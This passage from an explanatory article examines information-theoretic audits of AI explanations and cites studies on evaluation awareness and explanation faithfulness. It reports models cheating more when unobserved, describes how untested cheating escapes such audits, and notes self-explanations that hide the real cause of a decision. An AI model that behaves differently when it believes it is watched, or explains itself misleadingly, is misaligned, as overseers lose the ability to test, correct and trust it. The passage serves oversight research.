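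An audit would not detect the missing 0.0015 bits, because the certificate's margin with 10,000 test cases was 0.09 bits, about 60 times as large. Reducing the margin to 0.0015 bits would take about 150 million cases with the same kind of confidence interval (and a probability floor of 0.0001). Counting mismatches takes far fewer cases. An auditor who applies the rule about defaults to 30,000 random applications and compares the results with the model's decisions has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. This works only if the explanation implies a rule that the failures break, because an explanation that just restates each decision produces no mismatches.

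Mutual information can be misleading even when it is measured only on failures. When the credit model fails, it always does the opposite of its usual rule, so among the failures the explanation determines the output and gets a perfect score of 1 bit. Yet anyone who relied on the rule would be wrong every time. The log loss of a predictor trained on ordinary cases would reveal the problem, because the predictor would make confident, wrong predictions on the failures.

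A test set with equal numbers of failures and ordinary cases works better. W then has 1 bit of entropy, and the explanation that mentions only defaults provides no information about W. But someone has to recognise the failures first, and finding 5,000 of them by random sampling would take about 50 million inputs. In practice, such a test set will mostly contain kinds of failure that people already know about.

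The score on a balanced test set also doesn't show what an overseer will experience in normal use. Suppose an explanation includes a warning that appears on 99% of failures and 1% of ordinary cases. The warning carries 0.92 bits about W on the balanced set but only 0.00065 bits in normal use, where it appears on about 101 of every 10,000 inputs. Only one of those 101 is a failure. The warning is still very useful because the overseer can check 101 cases instead of 10,000.

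Measuring information in bits doesn't account for the cost of errors. If a missed failure costs $200,000 and a manual check costs $10, an overseer without the warning should check every input. Checking only the cases with a warning costs about $0.30 per input, including the cost of missed failures. The warning therefore saves nearly $10 per input, though it provides only 0.00065 bits. The 0.9985 bits about the output save nothing if the overseer can already see the decision.

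Weighting errors by their severity has precedents in feature selection. As Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm, so a method may choose features that lead to more false alarms but fewer missed cancers. An auditor could similarly multiply the predictor's loss on each case by the severity of an error there. This is equivalent to changing how often each case occurs, so giving failures 9,999 times the weight of ordinary cases has the same effect as balancing the test set. But weighting can't help if the sample contains no failures, and a random sample of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none.

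### When tests differ from use

A certificate from tests can carry over to real use with a looser bound. If no kind of input is more than r times as common in use as in the tests, the predictor's average loss in use is at most r times its average loss in the tests, because losses are never negative. A bound of 0.19 bits becomes 0.38 if r is 2, and if r is 6 it exceeds the output's 1 bit and is worthless. The date fault might affect one test case in 10,000 but one applicant in 100 at a branch that writes dates differently, and the explanation would then leave out 0.08 bits there instead of 0.0015.

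If some inputs occur in use but never in tests, there is no finite r. Models that recognise tests can create this problem. Let T be 1 if the model classifies an input as a test and 0 otherwise. In the auditor's data T is always 1, so its entropy is zero and mentioning it cannot improve an explanation's score. If the model follows the rules when T is 1 and cheats when T is 0, an explanation that fully accounts for the tested behaviour gets a perfect score even if it omits the cheating.

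Current models often think about whether they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI, which examines leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

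A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. A judge model concluded from Mythos 5.2's internal values that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour, which an overseer would need in order to correct for it.

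Two experiments suggest that no simple correction will work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold, the uncertainty about whether Fable 5.2 will cheat on this task is 0.92 bits without the line and 0.37 bits with it, so the maximum information an explanation could carry about cheating depends on how the auditor words the test.

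Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compare how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

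The cross-entropy certificate needs no labels, so an auditor could also compute it on records of real use and compare the result with the one from tests. OpenAI is starting to directly track how behaviour differs between tests and real use, but a difference that involves only rare failures would be as hard to see in real records as in tests.

### What readers gain from explanations

Researchers can also skip the bounds and measure simulatability, which is how much explanations help a reader predict a model's behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers. The questions described, for example, a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign. A predictor saw a question, the model's answer and a second question that differed in at most two details. It then guessed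 the model's answer to the second question, once without the model's explanation and once with it.

The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, that removed about a third of the errors. The models' own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain information about the model itself and not just good arguments for its answer.

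The predictors were five AI models, so the gains might be larger or smaller for people. The test also has two limits that would remain with human predictors. The second questions came from real records, so the test can't distinguish a feature that the model uses from an exact copy that it ignores. A fault that affects one input in 10,000 also has about an even chance of not appearing in the 7,000 pairs of questions.

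Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An overseer who relied on the explanation to correct this behaviour would have focused on the stated principle and missed the effect of gender.

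Hiding bias was not the main problem in these cases. When the models predicted a person's income, their explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading if the second question changed the person's education, but no more likely if it changed sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty is describing how they use the most relevant facts, which is hardly more reassuring to an overseer than hidden bias.

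An explanation can also lead its readers to the same wrong answer. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's written reasoning to other models, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. On a set of medical calculations, sharing the reasoning raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of the added agreement was on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, got 45% of the calculations right with no reasoning text and 24% with text written by a much smaller model. Such text carries a lot of information about its author's answer but is a poor guide to whether that answer is right.

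Pal and colleagues also asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate reasoning texts for clarity, ease of following and their confidence that they had understood. Ratings rose with how consistently a text led models to the same answer and, less strongly, with how accurate the models were after reading it. The study compared only four kinds of text, and participants did no task with them, so it doesn't show whether the texts people liked helped them do anything better.

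Rossberg and colleagues show that explanations can be equally informative but differ in how well people think they understand them. They trained models to predict which customers would leave a telephone company and which patients smoked. For each dataset, one model used the five most informative features, and another used the five features that people had rated easiest to understand in a shortlist of informative ones. In the smoking data, the second model used age and weight instead of two blood measurements. The models' balanced accuracy, an average over the two classes, changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

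Sixty people then saw pairs of explanations and picked the one they understood better. The estimated chance of choosing the version with easier features was 64.5% for the telephone data and 71.5% for the smoking data. But when 59 other people rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, the average ratings differed by only 1.03 and 0.08 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. Both measures record how well people felt they understood, and Rossberg and colleagues leave a test of actual comprehension to future work.

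### Putting the user into the formula

A few researchers have tried to include the reader in the definition of information. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning* scores an explanation by I(E; f(X) | U), where U is the user's own summary of the input. When the features are normally distributed and the model is linear, the best explanation is the set of features that, together with U, leaves the least variance in the prediction.

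For example, suppose a prediction is 2X1 + X2 + X3, where the three features are independent and each have variance 1. The prediction's variance is 6, of which X1 accounts for 4. Showing X1 to a user who knows nothing about the input gives them ½ log₂(6/2) ≈ 0.79 bits about the prediction, and showing X2 gives them 0.13 bits. If the user already knows X1, showing it again gives them nothing, and showing X2 gives them 0.5 bits.

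The experiment in the paper had no human users. The task was to predict the brightness of a pixel in an aerial photograph of Helsinki from nearby pixels, and the "user" was the average brightness of those pixels.

In *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020) change the model to suit the user instead of choosing an explanation. Each training example comes with a user signal U, which could be a survey answer or a measurement of brain activity. Training minimises the usual prediction error plus λ times H(f(X)|U), so the model learns to give similar outputs to inputs that seem similar to the user. In their example of detecting hate speech on social media, U is whether a message contains certain keywords, which again stand in for a person.

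As λ grows, the model becomes easier to predict but may become less accurate. A model that always gives the same output has zero entropy and is perfectly explainable by this measure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can help or harm accuracy, depending on the quality of the user's signal. If the user associates hate speech with the wrong words, the penalty pushes the model towards the same mistake.

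Both formulas also assume that users draw the right conclusions from what they know. Suppose half of the applicants whose explanation mentions high debt are refused, but a user believes 90% are. The user's average log loss on these applicants is 1.74 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who guesses 50%. The explanation has made this user's predictions worse, which mutual information can't show because it is never negative.

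None of these studies compares an information bound with how well people oversee a model. The closest evidence is about people's opinions of explanations, and someone who rates an explanation highly might still miss a failure. For example, Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between RORA's scores and human ratings of rationales.

The predictor in the cross-entropy certificate could be a person, so a direct comparison is possible in principle. Participants would read explanations and state a probability for each possible output. But with 300 judgements, the number Rossberg and colleagues collected for each dataset in their paired comparison, the margin would be 0.52 bits even if every judgement were independent. By contrast, 300 independent judgements would measure people's accuracy at catching planted failures to within 8 percentage points.
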